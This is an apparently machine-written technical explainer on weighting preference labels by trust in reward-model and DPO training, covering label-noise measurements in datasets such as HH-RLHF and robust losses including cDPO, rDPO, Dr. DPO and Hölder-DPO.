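# Weighting preference data by how far its source can be trusted, in reward-model and direct-preference training

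## Preference labels, their sources and the standard training losses

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which response someone judged better. Developers use these comparisons late in a language model's training, once it can write fluent text, to steer it towards answers that people find helpful, accurate or safe. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model on these comparisons to give responses a numerical score, then adjusts the language model until its responses score well. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

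Standard reward-model training and direct-preference training both count every label equally, although the labels may come from specialists, hurried crowd workers, other language models or anonymous visitors to a website. To weight preference data by trust, a developer estimates how far a label, or its source, can be trusted and uses that estimate to set how strongly the label affects the model.

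### From one comparison to a change in the model

Suppose a prompt asks at what temperature water boils on a 3,000-metre mountain. Response A gives about 90 °C and a one-line reason. Response B is longer and friendlier but gives 100 °C. An annotator picks A, and this choice is the label. The prompt, the two responses and the label make one preference pair.

Training needs a rule that connects such choices to scores, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each response a hidden score r, the reward, and makes the chance of a choice depend on the difference:

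P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen. If A scores 1 point higher, it has a 73% chance of being chosen, and if it scores 5 points higher, the chance is 99.3%. The model therefore allows for some "wrong" choices, which should be common when the scores are close and very rare when they are far apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists ways in which real people depart from the model: their preferences are sometimes circular, and different annotators want different things.

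To train a reward model, one looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Write m, the margin, for the score of the response that the label favours minus the score of the other. The loss on one pair is then

loss = −log σ(m), with m = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

DPO reaches the same expression by a detour. The second stage of RLHF maximises reward while a penalty of strength β keeps the language model π close to a reference model π₀, usually the same model before preference training. That problem has an exact solution, in which π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved this formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, so

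m = β · (log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

and the loss is again −log σ(m). Only the way of computing the margin has changed. A remedy for bad labels that works on the margin can therefore serve in both kinds of training. The same goes for several rival methods: Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, write DPO and two of its competitors as one formula in which only the function applied to the margin differs.

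The slope of −log σ(m) with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m). Each training step therefore pushes the margin up in proportion to σ(−m), which is one minus the probability the model currently gives the label.

| Margin m | Probability of the label, σ(m) | Loss | Pull, σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
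| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Pairs whose labels disagree most with the model's scores get the largest weight in the gradient. That is sensible if the labels are right, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. But when the model already ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label gets more weight than a right one. Suppose the model scores the correct answer about boiling water one point above the other. A correct label gets a weight of 0.27. If the annotator records B by accident, the margin becomes −1 and the pair pushes the model in the opposite direction with a weight of 0.73. The ratio of the wrong label's weight to the right one's is e^m, where m is the model's margin in favour of the correct answer. It is about 2.7 here and grows to about 20 when the margin is three points.

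Even when the loss pulls hard towards a faulty label, the model may not learn it. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 training pairs, and collected 3,873 records whose labels the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro judged faulty. They then ran DPO on a 9-billion-parameter model for one pass through the data. After 100 steps, the loss on the faulty records was close to the loss on clean ones. By step 1,200, it was 0.955 on the faulty records and 0.543 on the clean ones, where a model with no preference between the responses would score 0.69. The model agreed with the recorded label on only 41% of the faulty records, presumably because similar pairs with sound labels outnumbered them. Repairing the flagged labels and retraining raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about half a percentage point, so the faulty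 labels did a small amount of damage in this case.

### Who supplies the labels, and how they go wrong

Much human preference data comes from paid annotators, whom developers hire through vendors. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical small contract as worth around half a million dollars, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and warns buyers that they will probably discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. For harder material, vendors recruit experts. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used more than 6,400 annotators and required a relevant degree for science questions and software work experience for code.

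A language model can also produce the labels, and this AI judge is far cheaper than paid human annotators. However, the quality of the data is then limited by the quality of the judge. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which labelled two widely used datasets, scored only 86% on a standard test of preference judgments. Ordinary users also supply labels when they choose between two chatbot answers or press a thumbs-up button. Anyone can vote on an open platform, including bots and people with a stake in the result. A program can also build pairs without a judge, for instance by pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one.

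Developers often know little about the provenance of their labels, meaning where they came from and how they were collected. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of the collection methods.

A label that points the opposite way from the true preference is a flip, and the share of flips in a dataset is its noise rate, ε. Flips have several causes, which call for different treatment. Annotators can make random slips on any pair, and low effort produces errors that look much the same. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and guesses at random on the rest. An annotator who guesses on 40% of the pairs will mislabel 20% of the clear ones. Im and Li distinguish flips of this kind, which affect all pairs at the same rate, from uncertainty, which concentrates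 errors on pairs whose responses are nearly equal in quality.

Systematic bias is worse than either because its errors do not cancel out as the number of labels grows. Annotators tend to favour long answers, certain formatting, a strong opening, or agreement with what the user already believes, and a reward model can learn to score these features as quality. AI judges add biases of their own. Attackers who deliberately mark the worse response as better also introduce errors in a consistent direction, which makes the errors more harmful but also, at least in principle, possible to undo.

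In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, and judged them "about the same" in 148 of 821 cases (18%). Without a tie option, they would have had to choose almost at random in those cases. Even when annotators can record ties and degrees of preference, developers usually reduce their answers to binary labels before training a reward model. Wang and colleagues offered annotators no tie option, averaged their scores, and trained the reward model without the pairs whose average rounded to zero.

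Some unreliability in preference labels comes from the response pair rather than the annotator. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) re-annotated part of HH-RLHF and sorted six sources of unreliability into human-related and data-related ones. One source is that annotators agree on what a response contains but disagree on how much severity is acceptable. It is doubtful whether this is a fault, and disagreement that reflects different values certainly is not one.

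### Measurements of noise

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) drew on earlier publications to estimate, in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, that 20–40% of the pairs in alignment data are noisy. They define noise as departure from the ground truth, meaning the correct preference as known independently of the labels, for example from a domain expert. Not all the entries in their table measure this. Several record how often a reward model or AI judge disagreed with human labels, which treats the human labels as the truth. The entry for humans, 19–37% on a set of chatbot questions called MT-Bench, appears to be 100% minus the 63–81% agreement between human raters that Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023.

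Their experiments give stronger evidence, because they controlled the noise. They used a small language model of 770 million parameters to generate pairs of responses for summarising Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue. They treated a large reward model's preferences as the correct labels and corrupted them at a chosen rate. They then trained with DPO and measured how often the trained model beat the version from before DPO. Up to a noise rate of 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%. At the same noise rate, random flips did about as much harm as errors concentrated on pairs of similar quality.

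The loss explains part of this pattern. If the data contain many copies of one clear pair and a share ε of the labels are flipped, the correct labels push the margin m up with a total force of (1 − ε)σ(−m) and the flipped labels push it down with εσ(m). These forces balance at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at 20% noise, 0.41 at 40%, 0.20 at 45% and zero at 50%. Flips of this kind therefore shrink the learned margin, but reverse it only when they exceed half the labels. Im and Li prove a related result that, with enough well-separated pairs, test error stays near zero until the noise rate is close to one half.

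Gao and colleagues also found that neither a stronger tie to the reference model nor more dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network during training) helped with label errors. Discarding pairs whose responses were close in quality helped when the errors were in such pairs, even though it removed more than half the data. It did not help when labels were flipped at random. The filter also relied on scores from the model that defined the correct labels, and no real project has such a model. The models tested were small, even for 2024.

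Later estimates show how much a noise rate depends on the method. HH-RLHF has several:

- Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions, and it flagged 39%.
- *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels and counted the pairs on which the model contradicted them: 25%.
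- Song and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare randomly drawn training pairs with a conflicting neighbour, and it faulted 14.9% of them.

None of these figures comes from checking labels against known answers. The 39% is a share of 321,600 single responses, two per pair, and is probably too high because a response that won its comparison may still be poor by an absolute standard. The same program flagged 48% of SHP, a dataset built from online forum votes, and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. A reward model trained on the labels learns some of their errors and makes others of its own, although flipping the 25% did improve the model that *RLTHF* trained afterwards. The verdicts of AI arbitrators depend on which model is used. Song and colleagues gave pairs from the test split to three models from different companies, and all three agreed on only 48% of them. Gemini had confirmed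 191 errors in that split, but only 38 of them remained when the models had to be unanimous.

### Agreement between raters, and with oneself

Published agreement scores vary just as widely, mostly because people compute them at different stages of cleaning, so a high score in a dataset's documentation may reflect the filtering more than the annotators. The usual statistic is weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and which penalises large differences more than small ones. Wang and colleagues report 0.89, after collecting three to five labels per pair, keeping the three that agreed best, and removing pairs on which even those three were far apart. For labels without such selection, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found 0.268 in a dataset with four annotators per pair, and 0.389 for preferences derived from the ratings in HelpSteer2, a predecessor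 of HelpSteer3. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two human reviews of each annotation.

On subjective questions, raw agreement falls close to chance. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with one another 56% of the time.

When the same person answers a question twice, differences of taste between people can't explain a changed answer. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 of their comparisons again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response in 68% of cases overall, in 74% where they had first called one response much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better. This sample is tiny, but larger datasets of ratings, rather than comparisons, also show inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect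 Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines near-identical items that one annotator had scored more than once on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in another, where the items were matched more loosely. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The less consistent annotators also rated harmful prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so averaging over all annotators would not remove the effect.

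A 32% rate of changed answers corresponds to an error rate of only 20% if each of two labels is right with probability p and the errors are independent. The labels then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 68% when p = 0.8. On the same assumptions, the 19–37% for human labels on MT-Bench would correspond to error rates of roughly 11–25%.

Independence is a strong assumption, and when annotators share a bias, their agreement overstates their accuracy. Two annotators who both like long answers will agree even when both are wrong, and one annotator with a fixed bias will repeat the same error when asked again. Research on text coding, in which people or models assign categories to passages, also shows that agreement is an imperfect measure of correctness. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models differed from human coders mainly on texts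 that also divided the humans, so much of the apparent model error came from ambiguous material. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) had a verifier choose between human and AI codings without knowing which was which. For several categories on which the human coders agreed fairly well, the verifier chose the AI's coding more often.

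## Three ways to write trust into the loss

A developer who has estimated how far to trust a label can put the estimate into the loss −log σ(m) in three ways. The estimate can multiply the whole loss, serve as the probability that the label is correct, or multiply the margin m. These forms treat a doubtful label quite differently, and most later methods build on one of them.

### The three forms

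The simplest is a multiplier, the trust weight w:

loss = −w log σ(m)
pull = w σ(−m)

As before, the pull is the upward push on the margin, so a negative pull lowers the margin. A multiplier cannot usefully reverse a label. Setting w = −1 changes the pull to −σ(−m), whose magnitude grows as the margin falls, so training drives the margin towards minus infinity. Swapping the two responses instead gives a pull of −σ(m), which shrinks towards zero as the model learns the corrected label.

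The second form treats the label as a report that may be wrong. With probability η, the annotator's reliability, the label matches the true preference, and otherwise it is the opposite:

loss = −log[η σ(m) + (1 − η) σ(−m)]
pull = (2η − 1) σ(m) σ(−m) / [η σ(m) + (1 − η) σ(−m)]

At η = ½ the label is a coin toss and the pull is zero. At η = 0 the label is always wrong and the pull is −σ(m), exactly as if someone had swapped the responses. Crowd-BT, a ranking method from 2013, gives each annotator one such number. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give one to each comparison. (How to estimate η is a separate problem, for later sections.)

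The third form, signed trust, multiplies the margin by a factor α:

loss = −log σ(αm)
pull = α σ(−αm)

A source with α = ½ answers as though it saw only half of the real difference between the responses, and one with α = −1 prefers whatever the others reject. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) learn one α per expert while training simulated robots from comparisons of the robots' movements. The data alone cannot determine the signs of the α values, because reversing the sign of every α and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

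| Form | Trust 0 | Trust ½ | Trust 1 | Can it reverse a label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier w | ignored | half the pull | plain loss | no |
| Flip probability η | reversed | ignored | plain loss | yes, below ½ |
| Signed trust α | ignored | margin counts half | plain loss | yes, below 0 |

The second and third forms describe different kinds of error. An annotator with η = 0.8 mislabels a fifth of all pairs, however obvious they are, while a source with α = 0.5 mostly goes wrong on close calls. If the true scores differ by 1 point, the two pick the better response 64% and 62% of the time, a difference that is hard to detect. If the scores differ by 6 points, they pick it 80% and 95% of the time. Im and Li draw the same distinction between mislabelling and uncertainty. Their formula for uncertain labels divides the true reward gap by a constant ω, which is equivalent to signed trust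 with α = 1/ω.

Both forms also correct the margin for the errors they assume. Suppose many labels exist for one pair and 70% of them favour response A. The plain loss is minimised at a margin of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Applying the same multiplier to all these labels doesn't change that margin, because it scales the terms for A and B equally. With η = 0.8 the margin rises to 1.61, and with α = 0.5 to 1.69, because both forms model part of the disagreement as coming from the source.

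### A label that the model contradicts

In the question about boiling water, if an annotator records the wrong answer as better and the model scores the correct one three points higher, the label's margin is −3. The plain loss pulls the model towards this label with a force of 0.953. A multiplier of 0.5 reduces the force to 0.476, and signed trust of 0.5 reduces it to 0.409. With η = 0.8, nominally the highest trust of these settings, the force is only 0.119.

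| Margin m | Plain loss | w = 0.5 | η = 0.8 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.499 | 0.007 | 0.476 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.476 | 0.119 | 0.409 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.366 | 0.326 | 0.311 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.134 | 0.185 | 0.189 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.091 |

As the contradiction grows, the pull approaches w under a positive multiplier and α under positive signed trust. Under the flip probability, the pull peaks at a margin of −0.69 (for η = 0.8) and then falls towards zero.

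The reason is that the second form always has another explanation available. However lopsided the pair, an annotator with η = 0.8 has at least a 20% chance of reporting the wrong answer, so the loss on one label can never exceed −log 0.2 = 1.61. The other two forms make a strongly contradicted label almost impossible, and the only way to reduce the loss is to move the margin. Rearranging the gradient shows the same thing. The pull equals ρ − σ(m), where

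ρ = η σ(m) / [η σ(m) + (1 − η) σ(−m)]

is the probability that the label is correct, given both the annotator's reliability and the model's present scores. At m = −3 an annotator who is right 80% of the time is probably wrong about this pair: ρ is 0.17.

This is desirable if the model is right, but if it is wrong, the labels that could correct it have less effect. When the model is mistaken by six points, each correct label exerts a pull of 0.007, about 136 times less than under the plain loss. The danger arises once the model has learned something false. There is little danger at the very start of DPO, because the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and correct and flipped labels pull equally hard.

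Luo and colleagues describe how that can happen even if most labels are correct. In a concrete version of their abstract case, the longer response is the wrong one in a minority of pairs, and annotators pick it anyway. Every label then favours the longer response. Ordinary DPO drifts towards preferring length, and a correction that starts from that model marks hardly any labels as doubtful and stays near it. Their own method starts from a DPO fit, and its consistency proof assumes that this first fit already points in the right direction. When they fine-tuned a language model on data with known random flips, at most half of the comparisons that the method marked as doubtful had actually been flipped.

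### When a constant multiplier changes little

A multiplier avoids this problem, but in a flexible model it may eventually have almost no effect. If two pairs do not conflict and have weights of 1 and 0.1, the loss on each keeps falling as its margin grows, and a model with enough parameters can raise both margins. The smaller weight slows the second margin's growth but does not limit how large it can get. Weights matter in the long run only when the model cannot fit all the labels at once. If one pair carries a label for A with weight 1 and a label for B with weight 0.25, the combined loss is lowest at a margin of log 4 = 1.39, and a different ratio of weights would give a different margin.

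The evidence comes from research on importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on rare or under-represented examples. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights between the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data most of them made no visible difference to how often a network answered "dog". On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models (each a majority vote of nine runs) gave the same answer. Runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed about as much, at 78%. Flipping 5% of the training labels hardly changed the result, since the networks could memorise the flipped labels too.

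Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for linear models. If some setting of the parameters fits every example, gradient descent turns towards the solution with the widest gap between the classes, whatever the positive weights. If no setting fits every example, the weights determine the solution on the conflicting part of the data. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple intuition for the first result. A weight of 3 amounts to three copies of an example, and extra copies do not change the widest gap. They trace the problem to the tail of the logistic loss, which shrinks exponentially. When they used a loss with a polynomial tail, which shrinks more slowly, the weights kept their effect.

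Changing the weights during training does not help either, as long as each weight settles at a positive value. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved this for linear models and very wide networks in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. They also showed that regularization, which penalises large parameters, matters only when it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

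None of these studies used preference data, but the argument should apply to reward models, because the Bradley–Terry loss is the same logistic loss applied to a difference of scores. It should also apply to DPO, because the constant β only rescales the margin, and the loss still keeps falling as the margin grows.

Preference training rarely runs long enough to reach this limit, though. Im and Li note that developers stop after a limited number of steps to avoid overfitting, and they build their theory around that case. In the audit of HH-RLHF by Song and colleagues, the model still disagreed with most of the faulty labels after one pass through the data, so it was far from fitting every pair. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the share of sentence pairs it classed as paraphrases took more than 100 passes to stabilise under extreme weights.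 Developers usually stop such training after three or four passes. In the theory of Xu and colleagues, the bound on the remaining distance to the limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps.

In the meantime, weights change the order in which the model learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the plain loss, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 and the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights that favoured the rare digits, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. By analogy, a low weight on a careless annotator's labels makes the model learn that annotator's peculiarities later, and stopping early keeps some of them out.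 The effect of w = 0.5 therefore depends on the learning rate and the stopping point, and doubling the number of passes over the data weakens it.

Model size matters too. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies networks in which only the last layer is trained, on data that this layer cannot fit perfectly. In that setting, weights still have an effect at the end of training, but the right weight is larger than the usual rule gives. If a rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per trainable parameter, the usual rule gives it a weight of 4 and the paper's formula gives 7. A reward model trained on top of a frozen language model is in a similar position. With Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the last layer receives 4,096 numbers per response, and HH-RLHF contains about 40 times that many pairs.

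Under signed trust, a flexible model trained to the end gives a half-trusted source larger margins than a fully trusted one. This is because, with α = 0.5, a pair needs a margin of 2 to reach the same loss as a fully trusted pair with a margin of 1. The effect already shows in the table above, where the pull at a margin of 3 is about twice as strong with α = 0.5 as with the plain loss. A low positive α weakens a source's influence where the model contradicts it, but strengthens it where the model already agrees.

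### Weighting, filtering and soft labels

Filtering deletes doubtful pairs, which amounts to setting w to zero. Deleting a pair differs in kind from giving it a small weight, because a flexible model can eventually fit a pair with a weight of 0.01 but never trains on a deleted one. When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the network's predictions shifted towards the other, and weights meant to compensate did not reverse the shift. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists both filtering and weighting methods. fDPO drops a pair when the model's own response earns a higher reward than the response labelled as preferred, while DPO-rc keeps every pair and multiplies its loss by the difference in reward.

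In the last-layer experiments, Stromberg and colleagues found that weighting worked better than deletion, and that the advantage grew as data became scarcer. Filtering also wastes labels that are consistently wrong. This is Hosseini and colleagues' main argument for signed trust, since an expert who always picks the worse option is as informative as one who always picks the better one. However, reversing a source's labels works only if the source is consistently wrong. When their simulated adversary gave reversed answers only some of the time, its learned trust was near zero or slightly positive.

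Each treatment seems to suit some of the labels in real preference data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and ranked the training pairs by their average margin, which was negative for about 25% of them. They trained new reward models on one tenth of the ranked data at a time. Models trained on a tenth from the lowest fifth of the ranking did worse than chance on held-out pairs, those trained on a tenth from the next fifth scored about 50%, and the rest of the data was useful. This suggests reversing the labels in the first group, ignoring the second and trusting the remainder, although the ranking comes from models that learned from the same labels.

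A soft label replaces the verdict "A is better" with a probability p, such as 0.8, and asks the model to match it:

loss = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)
pull = p − σ(m)

The soft-label loss looks like the flip-probability loss with p in place of η, so the two are easy to confuse. Luo and colleagues note that the soft-label loss is an upper bound on the flip-probability loss, because it averages the logarithms instead of taking the logarithm of the average. The flip-probability loss raises the margin in proportion to ρ − σ(m), where ρ falls when the model contradicts the label. The soft-label loss replaces ρ with p, which stays fixed. At m = −3, this gives 0.753 for a soft label of 0.8, more than six times the 0.119 for η = 0.8. The soft label stops raising the margin at 1.39 and lowers it beyond that point, while η = 0.8 keeps raising it. A soft label below ½ reverses the preference, and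 Wang, Zheng and colleagues use this to correct pairs on which their ten models contradict the annotator.

A soft label of 0.8 means that four in five people would choose A, whereas a reliability of 0.8 means that this annotator reports the true preference four times in five. Reliability doesn't measure how strong that preference is. A soft label of 0.5 trains the model to score the responses equally, which suits a real tie. A flip probability of 0.5 removes the label's influence on training, which is appropriate when the label comes from a bot that clicks at random.

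Even for real splits of opinion, matching the probability may be the wrong aim. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) turns the soft label p into signed trust, α = 2p − 1, so an even split has no influence. Because p lies between ½ and 1, α is never negative. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, the ordinary soft-label loss reproduced the training data faithfully, including a cluster of common but poor actions, and the resulting policy chose from that cluster most often. Plain DPO and the signed version put weight on the better actions. In language-model experiments with labels simulated by an AI judge, the signed version also outperformed soft labels, most clearly when the data were mostly moderately confident preferences.

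## Losses that assume one noise rate for the whole dataset

Soft labels need a probability p for each pair, which developers seldom have. The simplest substitute is a single value for the whole dataset. If about a fifth of the labels are flipped, every label gets p = 0.8. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed this in 2023 as conservative DPO (cDPO). It applies label smoothing, an older technique from classification, to preference pairs. Like the other losses in this section, it needs no information about who produced which label.

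### Two corrections with opposite signs

Write L(m) for the plain loss −log σ(m). Conservative DPO is then the soft-label loss with p = 1 − ε for every pair:

loss = (1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m)
pull = σ(−m) − ε

A pair's margin therefore settles at log((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.39 for ε = 0.2. This limits the damage when a flexible model memorises a flipped label, but it also limits the margin on correctly labelled pairs. Smoothing also doesn't undo the noise. With many copies of one clear pair, a fifth of them flipped, the margin already settles at 1.39 under the plain loss. Under cDPO with ε = 0.2, it settles at 0.75, as if 32% of the labels were flipped.

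Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it. Their loss is known as rDPO:

loss = [(1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)
pull = σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε)

To see why subtraction works, let m be the margin in favour of the truly better response. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it is a flip, and m and −m trade places. The average loss is therefore

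{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] + ε[(1 − ε)L(−m) − εL(m)]} / (1 − 2ε)

The L(−m) terms cancel. The coefficients of L(m) add up to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, which cancels the denominator and leaves L(m). The rDPO loss averaged over the random flips therefore equals the plain loss on clean labels, so it is an unbiased estimate of that loss.

Correcting the loss for label noise makes the estimate noisier. Because L(−m) − L(m) = m, the corrected loss on a single label has a standard deviation of |m|√(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε), or 0.67|m| at 20% noise and 2.45|m| at 40%. In Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee, the error in the learned parameters grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). The number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows by the square of that factor, so 20% noise requires 2.8 times as many pairs, 40% requires 25 times and 45% requires 100 times.

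The same identity puts both losses in a simpler form:

cDPO = L(m) + εm
rDPO = L(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε)

As m grows, L(m) shrinks to zero and the rDPO loss falls towards minus infinity. Most pairs in a real dataset appear only once, so a model with enough parameters can keep lowering the loss by raising the margin of every recorded label, including flipped ones. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to m never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 at 20% noise and 2 at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee rules out this unlimited decrease by assuming that the model's outputs are bounded. In practice, a developer has to stop training early.

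Early in training, DPO, cDPO and rDPO have nearly the same effect. When every margin is zero, cDPO multiplies the DPO gradient by 1 − 2ε for every pair, and rDPO divides it by 1 − 2ε. The three gradients therefore point in the same direction and differ only in size, and optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient, remove most of that difference.

Im and Li's theory of the plain losses covers this early stage and contains the same factor, with the number of pairs needed growing at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Subtracting the noise therefore removes a bias but does not make a noisy label more informative. In their theory, the harm from noise also depends on how well the model's internal representations separate the two classes. If the classes overlap, accuracy declines sooner, and the error rises almost linearly close to 50% noise.

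Im and Li checked this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements written to test a model's dispositions. The model tolerated more noise before losing accuracy on the set whose classes were 18 units apart in its final layer than on the set whose classes were 5 units apart. An instruction-tuned version separated the classes better in both sets and tolerated more noise. Im and Li suggest measuring this separation before training and using a noise-aware loss if the classes are poorly separated, but they did not test one.

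### When the assumed rate is wrong

Both methods require a value for ε. TRL, an open-source training library, still includes rDPO, and users can set the flip probability to any value from 0 up to, but not including, 0.5, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the rate as known in their theory but choose it by held-out accuracy in practice. Held-out labels contain flips too, but random flips do not change which model scores best, because the observed accuracy is ε plus (1 − 2ε) times the true accuracy. On HH-RLHF they tried rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.1 worked best, which is below all the earlier estimates of this dataset's noise (15% to 39%).

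The formulas show why a low setting may be the safer one. Let c be the assumed rate and ε the true one. For a clear pair with many labels, each loss behaves like the plain loss on data with a different noise rate:

rDPO: (ε − c)/(1 − 2c)
cDPO: ε + c − 2εc

If the true rate is 30% and the developer assumes 10%, rDPO leaves an effective noise rate of 25%, and the margin settles at 1.10. The correction is incomplete but still helps. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 30%, the effective rate is −50%. The upward and downward pushes on the margin then never balance, and a constant push of 0.5 keeps raising it however much data there is. Conservative DPO is less sensitive to this error. In both cases it behaves as if 34% of the labels were flips, and the margin settles at 0.66. As long as both rates are below one half, it weakens preferences but doesn't reverse them.

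### Discounting labels that the model contradicts

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, avoid the noise rate with a loss called Dr. DPO:

loss = −β′ log(average of σ(m)^(1/β′))

The average runs over the pairs in a training batch. In the gradient, each pair is weighted by σ(m)^(1/β′) divided by the batch average of that quantity. A large β′ gives ordinary DPO, while a small one concentrates training on labels to which the model already assigns high probability. In the paper's example, two pairs have plain losses of 0.1 and 1.0. Their weights are 2.0 and practically zero with β′ = 0.1, and 1.42 and 0.58 with the default β′ = 1.

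Wu and colleagues derive the loss from distributionally robust optimization, which normally trains a model on the least favourable reweighting of its data. They describe their version as a worst-case method too, but its formula uses the most favourable reweighting, the one under which the recorded labels look most probable. Pairs with the highest loss therefore count least, which makes sense when the highest losses come from flipped labels.

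Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, ask for a stronger property, which statisticians call redescending. The influence of a flipped label should fall to zero as the model becomes certain that the label is wrong. Plain DPO fails this test, because its pull approaches 1 instead. Under cDPO the limit is 1 − ε, and under rDPO it is (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is even higher than for DPO. Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, has a setting γ, with a default of 2:

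loss = −(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ + γσ(m)^(1+γ)
pull = γ(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ σ(−m)²

| Margin m | DPO | cDPO, ε = 0.2 | rDPO, ε = 0.2 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.798 | 1.331 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.753 | 1.286 | 0.090 | 0.012 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.531 | 1.064 | 0.393 | 0.232 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.069 | 0.602 | 0.393 | 0.232 |
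| 3 | 0.047 | −0.153 | 0.381 | 0.090 | 0.012 |

The Dr. DPO column assumes a batch in which σ(m) averages 0.5. Fujisawa and colleagues list Dr. DPO among the losses that are not redescending. This is hard to reconcile with the weights that Wu and colleagues derive, because under those weights the influence of a strongly contradicted label vanishes as long as the batch contains other pairs.

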